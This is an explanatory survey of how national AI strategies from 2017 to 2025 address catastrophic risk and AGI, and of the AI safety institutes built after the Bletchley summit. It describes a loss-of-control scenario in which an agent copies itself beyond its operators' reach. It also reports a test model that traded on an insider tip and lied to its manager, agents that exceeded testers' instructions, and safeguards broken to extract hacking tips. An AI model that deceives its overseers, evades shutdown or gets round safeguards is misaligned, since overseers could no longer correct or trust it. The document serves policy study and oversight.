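# Safety and catastrophic risk in national AI strategies, 2017–2025

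## What is a national AI strategy, and how often do such strategies address catastrophic risk?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out what a state wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to get it. Most cover research funding, training, data, the use of AI in public services and some ethical principles. Scholars usually regard Canada's strategy, published in 2017, as the first, and China and Finland followed the same year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies in 205 states, including non-members of the UN. They found that 68 countries had published one by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with 30 more in preparation.

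The large comparative studies did not set out to count how many national AI strategies address catastrophic risk, meaning possible harm on a national or global scale. Their findings suggest that few do, but the evidence is weaker than the precise figures make it look.

The figure of 95 depends on how Faveri and Bhasin defined a national AI strategy. They included any document that was only about AI and covered the whole country, whatever its title, so action plans, strategic programmes and policy frameworks qualified. They excluded digital strategies in which AI is one subject among several, and plans for a single sector or part of the state, such as Canada's separate AI strategies for its federal public service and armed forces.

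A strategy is also different from a law. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies and provides for penalties, whereas a strategy usually binds nobody until a parliament or ministry acts on it. The distinction is less clear in some countries. Russia, for example, adopted its strategy by presidential decree. A summit declaration, such as the one governments signed at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, is a joint statement between states, and a government can sign one without changing its national strategy.

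### Accidents, misuse, loss of control and AGI

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that fails or behaves in ways its makers and users did not intend. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Its software had not recognised her as a pedestrian.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) gives the example of Ghana, where OpenAI documented attempts to influence the presidential election with generative AI. An example of catastrophic misuse would be a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help.

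Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there is "no clear path to regaining control". For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto servers its operators cannot reach and keep working after they try to switch it off. The *Consensus* judges that current systems are not capable enough for this, though evidence for some of the necessary skills is growing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of such scenarios as "weak" but considers the uncertainty large enough to deserve sustained study. It also argues that policy should keep misuse and loss of control apart because they call for different measures. Checking who buys access to a model may stop someone planning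 a poisoning, but it does nothing about a model that resists being shut down.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A system might qualify if it could learn the work of a lawyer, an engineer and a biologist as well as a capable person could. AGI is a level of capability, not a harm in itself, but it is included here because control over such a system would matter far more than control over a narrow one. Governments and researchers define AGI differently, which makes it harder to search for.

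Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk, which affects how to read the surveys. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reserves the term for threats to humanity as a whole, its lasting disempowerment, or a collapse too severe to recover from. A government might therefore plan for a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted attack on its power grid without planning for existential risk.

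### Mention, commitment, instrument

A government can give a risk three levels of attention. If its strategy says that "advanced AI could help terrorists make pathogens", that sentence is a mention. A promise in the strategy to test new models for this danger is a commitment. If the government then names a laboratory to do the testing and gives it a budget, or passes a law that requires developers to hand over their models, it has created an instrument.

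The difference matters because a government can mention a risk while committing itself to almost nothing. In a 2023 report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, J.P. Singh and Amarda Shehu analysed 54 national plans and described them as often "performative", meaning that governments write them partly for an audience abroad. They proposed also looking at "policy depth", which is close to checking for instruments because it includes the range of the field a country's policies cover and the institutions and money it has committed.

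However, Singh and Shehu's method could not have found much about catastrophic risk. They ran a topic model, a program that groups words by how often they occur together, over 213 policy documents. The topics that stood out included transport, education, data ethics and regulation. A topic model picks up what many documents discuss at length, so a single paragraph about losing control of AI would be absorbed into a larger topic.

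### What the largest surveys coded

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies, listed the recurring themes, and then reread every document to mark each theme as present or absent. Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming a leader in AI in 59. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. Faveri and Bhasin suspect that the security figure is low partly because governments cover security in separate strategies. The same could well be true of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

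Their full list of themes has three entries that relate to safety: "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". It has none for misuse, loss of control, catastrophe or AGI. The authors don't single out any of the three safety entries when they discuss their results.

This is moderately good evidence that catastrophic risk is not a common theme, but poor evidence about any particular country. The list came from the texts, so it would probably include loss of control of AI if dozens of governments had written about it. But a strategy with a careful passage on AGI and one that merely calls for AI to be safe would both get the same mark under "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks", regardless of how much each wrote on the subject.

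The sample also leans towards early documents. By Faveri and Bhasin's count, 51 of the 74 strategies date from 2022 or earlier, so nearly all of those came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and well before the first AI safety summit. They suggest that future rounds of coding should add AI safety frameworks to the list.

The paper also excludes strategies not written in English. Its main text counts 11 of these, but its appendix marks 20, including those of Taiwan, Switzerland and Chile. If the appendix is right, the 74 texts come from noticeably fewer than 74 countries, because the paper counts updated strategies as separate documents.

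An earlier study, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), did include risk. It rated 34 strategies on six attributes, one of which, AI governance, had "risks" and "security" among its components. Each component was marked as either present or absent. Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Russia were all in the top group on governance. Yet the article also describes China as putting very little energy into constraining the possible harms of AI. A strategy can evidently be marked as covering risk even when the researchers who rated it think it does little about risk.

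### What word counts can and cannot show

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) counts ten keywords in official documents from eleven countries and the EU, and divides each count by the length of the text. It gives figures for every country except Russia, and reports that none of the documents deals with AGI.

The appendix lists the documents reviewed, and that list considerably changes the meaning of the second finding. Without it, the finding would seem to directly answer the question in this section's title, at least for AGI.

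| Country | "risk", share of words | "safe", share of words | What Koundouri and colleagues read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.885% | 0.681% | Proposals for AI guardrails and a consultation on safe and responsible AI |
| United Kingdom | 0.742% | 0.513% | The AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) and a House of Lords bill |
| United States | 0.516% | 0.301% | Two White House budget office memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI |
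| China | 0.046% | 0.139% | Rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and on AI in weather services |
| Norway | 0.053% | 0.057% | The national AI strategy (2020) |
| Japan | 0.230% | 0.035% | An interim report by government advisers and the AI promotion bill (both 2025) |

Koundouri and colleagues call the documents they studied "AI policy documents" in their abstract and laws in their conclusion, but the set is a mixture. For Norway, they read only the national strategy. For China, they did not read the 2017 national plan, and for the United Kingdom, they did not read the 2021 National AI Strategy, which contains a passage on AGI. They also included an American memo about procurement, which nobody would expect to discuss AGI. Their result therefore holds for the documents they chose, but it cannot support the claim that national strategies do not mention AGI.

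Even in the right documents, a search for "artificial general intelligence" would miss some relevant passages, because a government can describe machines that outthink people without using that term. Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consistent working definition of it.

The shares for "safe" also have problems. One of Australia's texts is titled *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, so every repetition of the title raises the figure. Each mention of an AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, also counts, even if the text makes no commitments. "Safe" also appears in sentences about road traffic, hospital equipment and the storage of personal data.

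China's figure looks especially fragile. All of its non-zero shares are multiples of about 0.046%, which is consistent with a text of roughly 2,160 words in which "safe" occurs three times. Two more occurrences would have moved China most of the way from Japan's end of the table to the United States' end.

Translation also makes mentions of safety hard to count. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so whether a sentence counts can depend on which word the translator picks. The Spanish word *seguridad* also has both meanings. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a survey of 40 countries by the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng's group, lists Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution, although the Argentine government had announced the unit as a tool against cybercrime. Zeng's group found safety-related laws or frameworks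 in 17 of the 40 countries, but added that most of the laws concern cybersecurity and information security.

The same survey comes closest to measuring how often national strategies address catastrophic risk. Zeng's group asked whether each government had a strategic plan for existential risk from AI. As of February 2025, they found none among the 40 countries, although 23 had signed the Bletchley Declaration. This is a demanding test, since neither a mention of existential risk nor a plan for lesser catastrophes would pass it.

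Governments can also do more than their strategies describe. Denford and colleagues place Canada and Japan in their lowest governance group, yet both countries set up AI Safety Institutes in 2024. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how well prepared countries are for the risks of the most advanced models. It therefore uses the national strategy as only one indicator, alongside safety institutes, research funding and arrangements for emergency response.

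### African strategies and the luxury argument

Close reading of a smaller set of strategies shows more clearly what their safety passages contain. Iluobe and Selvan read the strategies or policy frameworks of the African Union and several African countries, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. (They list and rate thirteen countries but give the number as twelve in their introduction.) They rated each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and the detail of its institutional arrangements.

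Development scored "high" in all thirteen. Safety scored "high" in two, Nigeria and Morocco, and "low" in six: Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. The other five fell in between. These counts also depend on which documents are treated as national strategies, because Faveri and Bhasin list Morocco's strategy as still in progress.

The safety passages mostly cover disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks and contrast them with "structural" ones, which are the concentration of AI-enabled power, the weakening of human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. The last two overlap with loss of control. They found almost no sustained discussion of structural risks in either the strategies or the speeches. Nigeria's strategy goes beyond mentioning risks and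 includes a formal framework for assessing them. But Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies of this kind tend to promise more than the state can carry out, so a strategy that scores well may not be put into practice.

One could defend the governments' priorities on the grounds that a state with few trained officials and little money has to choose, and hospitals, schools and electricity are more urgent than uncertain or distant AI risks. On this view, safety is a luxury good, which countries buy more of as they get richer, and a poor state is right to put it off. The businessman Tony Elumelu went further and said that Africa should not even be discussing AI while people lack electricity.

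Iluobe and Selvan grant the argument some merit. They reply that disinformation, the misuse of surveillance and job losses have already arrived, and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now, when it is easiest to prevent. They also argue that the trade-off between safety and growth comes partly from politics, because optimistic rhetoric plays down the constraints and large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

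The first reply is convincing for immediate risks, but less so for catastrophic ones. Deepfakes are already disrupting elections, but that does not give Zambia a reason to spend money on preventing loss of control, particularly when Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. Zambian rules would not reach the companies that build the most capable systems.

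Their own ratings also weaken the argument that safety is a luxury countries turn to as they grow richer, because the richer countries do not tend to score higher. Rwanda and Ethiopia, among the poorest of the thirteen, score "medium-high", while Egypt, considerably richer per head, scores "low". Thirteen ratings by two readers cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that something other than income influences the scores.

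Iluobe and Selvan argue that the structural risks call for international rules, because no country can manage these risks alone and the standards that a few governments are writing now will be hard to change once infrastructure and contracts depend on them. Their argument supports taking part in negotiations, which costs far less than a national testing laboratory. So far only one African country belongs to the international network of AI Safety Institutes.

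## What did the strategies of 2017 to 2022 say about accidents, misuse, loss of control and AGI?

China, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in their early AI plans to make AI systems safer or more reliable. The American and British documents also discuss how humans might lose control of machines, but neither includes funding for that problem. Most other governments wrote about research, skills and growth.

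### China: testing and certification

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aims to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. A paragraph in the opening chapter lists risks from AI, namely changes in employment, violations of privacy, and legal and diplomatic problems, and says China must minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

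A later chapter describes how the state would do this. Regulators would hold developers responsible for a system's design and separately supervise its use. Researchers would work out tests for properties such as complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system behaves as it does). The state would also build a test platform covering different fields of AI, certify products, and run an early-warning system. The only part with a date is the ability to assess and control AI security, which China was to have by 2025.

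The plan makes these commitments but creates no specific policy instruments to meet them. The State Council assigned the plan as a whole to a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology, but gave the testing system no budget or body of its own.

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, who translated China's AI plan, compared it to a list for Santa in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), because it said little about how to achieve its goals other than by spending money. They thought officials had included some phrases only to satisfy parts of the bureaucracy. But they also expected considerable resources to follow, and called the plan's attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". It is therefore hard to tell which safety measures the government meant seriously.

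The State Council's plan prioritized employment in its near-term work on risk and social ethics in its long-term work, and neither category covers catastrophes. Testing systems for uncertainty would help prevent accidents, but the plan's closest reference to a large-scale accident is half a sentence about preparing for emergencies in "complex AI scenarios".

On misuse, the State Council promised tougher discipline for data abuse and better cybersecurity for AI products. It did not discuss people using AI to make weapons or to hack. It also did not treat the state's own surveillance as a danger. The plan presents AI that can track "group cognition and psychological changes" as helping to keep society stable.

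The only possible reference to loss of control is the phrase "robot alienation", which the State Council listed among the international problems that China would help to study. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, discussed it in a comment under fortyeridania's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai explained that Chinese writers typically use the characters for Marx's theory of alienation, but that their literal meaning is closer to turning into something different or abnormal. He guessed that the drafters meant robots developing "alien/unaligned values". Another commenter passed on a friend's guess that the phrase meant people losing their jobs to robots. If Dai is right, the State Council mentioned a form of loss of control in 2017, but the phrase is so obscure that it is only weak evidence of concern about it.

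Dai also retranslated the passage on testing, because DigiChina had translated *anquan*, which means both safety and security, as "security" throughout. With "safety" instead, the passage reads as partly about systems that malfunction, not only about hackers and state secrets. The original probably covers both meanings, since it deals with secrecy and cybersecurity alongside interpretability.

The plan contains no warning about AGI and treats human-level ability as a goal. One of its research aims is to combine people and machines into systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also mentions keeping a human "in the loop", but as a way to get better results rather than as a safeguard.

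### The United States: a paragraph on self-improving machines

The American government had written about loss of control more plainly nine months earlier. In October 2016 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing, published the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan. The plan is narrower than a national strategy because it covers only research, but one of its seven priorities is safety and security. The chapter on that priority gives four reasons why AI systems may behave in unintended ways. One is "goal misspecification". Programmers cannot easily turn what people want into computer instructions, so a system may pursue a different goal. Another is that a system which keeps learning after its release may change in ways its makers cannot predict.

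The chapter ends with a paragraph on long-term safety. AI systems might one day become capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that the software would rewrite substantial parts of itself without a human programmer. NITRD called for research on four safeguards:

- systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
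- methods for a machine to work out what its users value
- values that a machine provably cannot alter when it rewrites itself

A footnote in the same chapter cites a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk, so the drafters evidently knew the literature.

However, the paragraph names no agency or sum of money. The plan discusses general AI separately, in an earlier chapter, as a long-term research goal that most AI researchers believed was "still decades away".

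The Trump administration updated the plan in June 2019. According to EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), a notice from an American privacy group, the update kept all seven priorities and added one on partnerships between the government, universities and companies. It also kept, word for word, the paragraph on self-improving systems and the sentence about general AI being decades away.

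Much of the new material on safety was about attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data a system learns from. IARPA and DARPA, which fund research for the intelligence services and the armed forces, had announced three programmes against such attacks in the previous seven months. The update lists no comparable programme for self-improving systems.

*Executive Order 13859*, which President Trump signed in February 2019, says even less about danger. It made American leadership in AI official policy, to be achieved through research, fewer barriers to testing and deployment, training for workers, public trust and open markets for American companies. It addresses safety mainly through technical standards, giving NIST, the federal standards agency, 180 days to produce a plan for standards that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. The order does not mention loss of control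 or AGI.

The administration knew how to turn an aim into a task with a responsible body and a deadline, and did so for standards, access to government data and protecting American technology from rivals.

### The United Kingdom: two commitments on catastrophic risk

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Most of it concerns investment, skills and the spread of AI through the economy. A page near the end, headed "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", begins with the statement that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system is one whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve.

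The page then discusses present dangers, including forms of misuse such as deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also mentions "unsafe future versions of the technology itself", which would cover accidents. It only implies loss of control, since it does not describe people failing to correct or shut down a system.

The government made two promises on these issues. The Office for AI, the unit that published the strategy, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks, including finding out how much technical expertise the government had (action 9). Officials would also try to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks", with help from researchers and the defence and security services (action 10).

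Actions 9 and 10 are both commitments. Action 9 is closer to an instrument because it names a responsible body, the Office for AI, but that office also had to deliver the rest of the strategy, and the document gives it no money or powers for this task. In Action 10, the government promises only understanding, and it could have kept that promise by holding a series of meetings.

The strategy gives no deadline for either action where it describes them, but the summary table at the front is slightly more specific. It lists setting up "horizon scanning" for AI safety, which means watching for coming developments, among the tasks for the next six months. It lists the work on catastrophic risks under "next 12 months and beyond", which has no end date.

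The page refers to one concrete instrument that bears on misuse, the National Security and Investment Act. The Act lets ministers intervene when investors buy into sensitive companies, and the government planned to use it against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". This might keep a hostile buyer away from a British AI company, but it would not address a dangerous system that the company built by mistake.

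It is hard to find any public record of what happened to actions 9 and 10 before 2023, when the government set up a taskforce on the most advanced models. Some of the work may have been secret, because national security bodies were to take part. But the government also missed a firmer deadline, publishing a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023 that it had planned for early 2022.

### Research, skills and ethics elsewhere

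*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) compared 18 strategies for CIFAR, the research organisation that runs Canada's AI strategy. It sorts their policies into eight areas, none of which is safety. The closest is ethical standards, which covers ethics councils and research on AI whose decisions people can explain. Fifteen of the 18 strategies put the most emphasis on scientific research or the use of AI by industry.

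Canada's strategy funded three research institutes and efforts to attract and keep AI researchers. France committed €1.5 billion in 2018 to a network of research institutes, open data and AI companies. India's 2018 strategy had no funding but set goals in all eight areas. The European Union's coordinated plan, published a day after Dutton's survey, mainly concerns investment, skills, data and ethics, though it briefly mentions the malicious use of AI.

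Nine of the 18 strategies had funding from the start, ranging from under $25 million in Australia to nearly $2 billion in South Korea. So half of these governments could fund the subjects they cared about most. One of the documents could still contain an isolated passage on AGI that Dutton's categories don't reflect. A survey of this kind would probably have missed the British page too, one of more than sixty.

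Russia's strategy, which President Putin approved in October 2019, discusses "strong" AI, another name for AGI. It presents a machine that can think and adapt like a person mainly as a difficult scientific problem for researchers to solve, and briefly adds that solving it could have negative as well as positive consequences.

### Why was there so little on loss of control?

The table applies the three levels of attention to the Chinese, American and British documents.

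| Document | Accidents | Misuse | Loss of control | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 plan | Commitment: testing and certification | Commitment, but only on data abuse and privacy | Possible mention: "robot alienation" | Human-level ability is a research goal |
| US, research plan of 2016 and 2019 | Commitment: research on reliability | Mention | Call for research on self-improving systems | Research goal, "decades away" |
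| US, executive order of 2019 | Instrument: NIST's plan for standards | Indirect: standards against attacks on AI systems | Nothing | Nothing |
| UK, 2021 strategy | Commitment: assessment of long-term safety | Instrument: screening of investors | Implied by "non-aligned" AGI | Commitment: assessment of long-term risks |

None of the three governments had an instrument for loss of control or AGI.

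The best-documented explanation is that officials thought AGI was remote. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a report that the White House published alongside the 2016 research plan. The White House report accepted what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

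The date was only part of their reasoning. They also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems and pay for research on longer-term ones. If that is right, a strategy loses little by leaving AGI out.

But that argument is right only if fixing today's systems prepares people for much more capable ones. The AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, told the White House that losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of other autonomous systems, and that the field could learn from existing safety engineering. Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed. He argued that a powerful system might find clever ways around its constraints, so researchers should start on the theory well in advance instead of building the system first and seeing what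 happens. A government that agreed with Critch would have had a reason to act in 2016 even if AGI was decades away.

The forecast of "decades" was also less reassuring than it sounds, because the same White House report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years away. That left a real chance that it would arrive earlier, perhaps during China's plan, which ran to 2030, or Britain's, which ran to 2031. The British government gave no date for AGI but still promised to assess the risk, so governments could address the subject despite uncertainty about timing.

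The strategies probably say so little about misuse because governments dealt with security elsewhere, as Faveri and Bhasin suspected. The British strategy refers to separate strategies for cybersecurity, defence and national resilience. The American executive order left the protection of AI technology to an action plan that officials could classify. The remoteness of AGI cannot explain the omission, because an AI-assisted cyberattack does not require AGI.

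It also matters who wrote the documents, because departments whose job is to promote a technology have little reason to dwell on how it could end in disaster. Creemers and colleagues saw the Chinese plan as the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and hoped AI would keep it relevant. The ministers for business and for digital policy signed the foreword to the British strategy.

Ignorance is the least convincing explanation, at least for the United States, because American officials had heard the case for worrying about loss of control. Among the public responses that MIRI reproduced, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four lines of research, including how to stop a machine from resisting interruption. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of "rogue AI" as a misunderstanding,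 and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept out of serious policy discussions. MIRI picked these responses because they were relevant to safety, so they don't show how common each view was. Officials accepted enough of the case for concern to make loss of control a subject for research, though not for policy.

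## What did governments build after the 2023 Bletchley summit?

After the Bletchley summit, about ten governments set up institutes to study and test the most advanced AI models. The British institute was the first state body to specialise in the safety of such models. Hardly any of these institutes can require a company to hand over a model or can block its release. Most governments created them outside their national AI strategies.

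### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley Declaration

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the three executives that year and later recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

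In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined a year later.

The Bletchley Declaration says that the most capable models could cause harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It covers accidents, misuse and loss of control in one paragraph, which few national strategies had done. It does not mention AGI or extinction.

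In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to cooperate on research and develop risk-based policies, but each could do so in its own way, with no deadline or budget. Signing therefore committed China to very little. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed with leading companies to work together on testing models.

### How an institute tests a model

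The British institute has published the most about its methods. It says it cannot test every release, so it starts by choosing the models it estimates are most likely to be dangerous, based partly on the computing power used to train them (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testers need more than the version of a model the public will use. They ask the developer for a version that does not refuse harmful requests and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, because a refusal might otherwise hide what the model can do. They also ask for regular discussions with the company's engineers.

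The tests come in three tiers:

- Automated question sets and tasks take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand.
- For a large jump, outside experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, and volunteers may attempt a task with and without it. This can take several weeks.

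The tests cover chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and how well a company's safeguards work. For loss of control, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help and adapt when people try to intervene. At Bletchley the institute showed an experiment by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, in which a model managed a fictional company's investments. The model acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. The institute warned that this single demonstration could not show how often models would behave this way in real use.

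The institute reports its findings to the developer, ideally before the model is released, and shares some of them with other parts of government. It publishes only a selection, because the details could help an attacker or let a company tune its model to the tests.

The institute does not formally fail models or certify them as safe. It also takes no responsibility for release decisions, so when it finds a problem, the developer can fix it, delay the release or go ahead anyway. In 2026 its testers broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the testing team, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His account is evidence that the reports lead companies to change their products, but it comes from the institute itself, and outsiders cannot check most of the institute's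 work.

The institute wanted to set in advance the test results that would oblige a developer to act, but its *Early lessons* described these thresholds as unfinished work. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds and not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below them, though the companies would judge for themselves whether they had kept that promise.

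Testing is itself risky because testers deliberately remove protections. In 2026 the institute had to report that AI agents it was testing had acted beyond its instructions. According to Eastern Eye, it admitted that it should not have given them unrestricted internet access without closer supervision, and it suspended some of its testing. The incident caused no real-world harm.

### Money, staff and powers

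The British body began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Unlike the 2021 strategy's promises on catastrophic risk, it had a budget and people to do the work. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had one AI researcher. In November the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 100 technical staff in 2026.

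*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared seven AI safety institutes. It put the British institute's budget at £100 million until 2030, which is too low. In the institute's founding document, the government called that sum an initial investment and promised further money every year for the rest of the decade, if the need continued. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, currently gives its funding as £66 million a year.

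The table combines the study's figures with more recent ones. A dash marks a figure that is missing from the study or described there as unclear. The study predates South Korea's institute.

| Body | Founded | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | None | Voluntary, often before release |
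| United States | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024–25 | About a dozen in 2024 | None | Voluntary, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Japan | February 2024 | – | – | None | Planned to rely on other institutes' evaluations |
| Singapore | May 2024, in a centre opened in 2022 | $37 million to set up the centre | – | None | Voluntary |
| South Korea | November 2024 | – | About 30 planned | None over releases | Voluntary |
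| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million | – | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | About 140 planned | Enforces the AI Act | Can demand access |

Some of the budgets are annual and others are one-off sums, so they are not directly comparable, but Britain clearly spends far more than the United States, where most leading developers are based. The New York Times reports that the American body will receive about $10 million in 2026.

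The EU AI Office is a regulator with a testing unit, whereas the other bodies do testing or research and advise. The Office applies the AI Act to general-purpose models, and under that law the European Commission can test a model, fine its developer and restrict or withdraw it from the market.

India and China acted later. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) examined the need for an Indian institute, and in January 2025 the government announced one that spreads the work across universities and other existing organisations. In China, Araujo and colleagues found only a loose network with little government involvement. In February 2025, several Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. It acts as a counterpart to the institutes abroad, but is a coalition rather than a new laboratory.

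### The international network

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul agreement but were not among them. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS just before the meeting, noted that the Seoul text gave the network no specific goals or working methods.

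Joint tests gave the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a concrete task. In one, led by Singapore, members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to break safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and AI graders were more reliable in some languages than in others. A company that tests its model only in English may therefore overestimate how safe it is in other languages.

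However, the exercise has little bearing on catastrophic risk. Anyone could download the two models, so the exercise did not show whether the network could get access to an unreleased one. Most of the harms it covered were also limited in scale. The British and American institutes did have access to an unreleased model when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1, but they worked as a pair, not through the network.

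### Did national strategies take up the subject?

Most of the institutes did not come from a national AI strategy. Britain's grew out of a taskforce and a summit, and Canada's out of a spending announcement. Singapore published its second national strategy in December 2023, a month after Bletchley. The strategy is mainly about talent, computing power and wider use of AI, but it also promises guardrails and better security under the heading of a trusted environment. The government had opened a centre 18 months before the strategy came out, and made it the country's safety institute five months after.

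Unlike its predecessors, the American research plan updated in May 2023 named existential risk from AGI among the long-term dangers. It was still a research agenda, and the White House announced the American institute separately that November. Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, but its 2024 draft strategy is one of the African strategies in which Iluobe and Selvan found little about the weakening of human oversight.

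South Korea's safety institute, by contrast, came directly from its national strategy. The September 2024 plan announced the institute, which opened two months later.

Speed probably explains the general pattern. A prime minister can announce an institute at a summit, while a strategy takes many months of consultation and may then stand for years. Anyone who looks only at how strategies treat catastrophic risk will therefore underestimate what these governments did in 2023 and 2024. The institutes were also less secure than the word "institute" suggests, because governments can easily rename or redirect a body that has no law of its own, as Britain and the United States did in 2025.

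### Voluntary access

The most common criticism is that companies can refuse the institute access. In 2024 a committee of British MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access for testing before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee considered this a breach of the agreement made at Bletchley and wanted the government to name the companies.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters reported that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that the institute regained access after 17 days, but conclude that it can no longer take that access for granted.

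Defenders of relying on companies' goodwill can point to the access it has given the British institute. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control, says that no other independent body has had comparable access to models before release. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it. Araujo and colleagues add that being part of the state probably helps the institute, because companies know that the government might legislate if they refuse.

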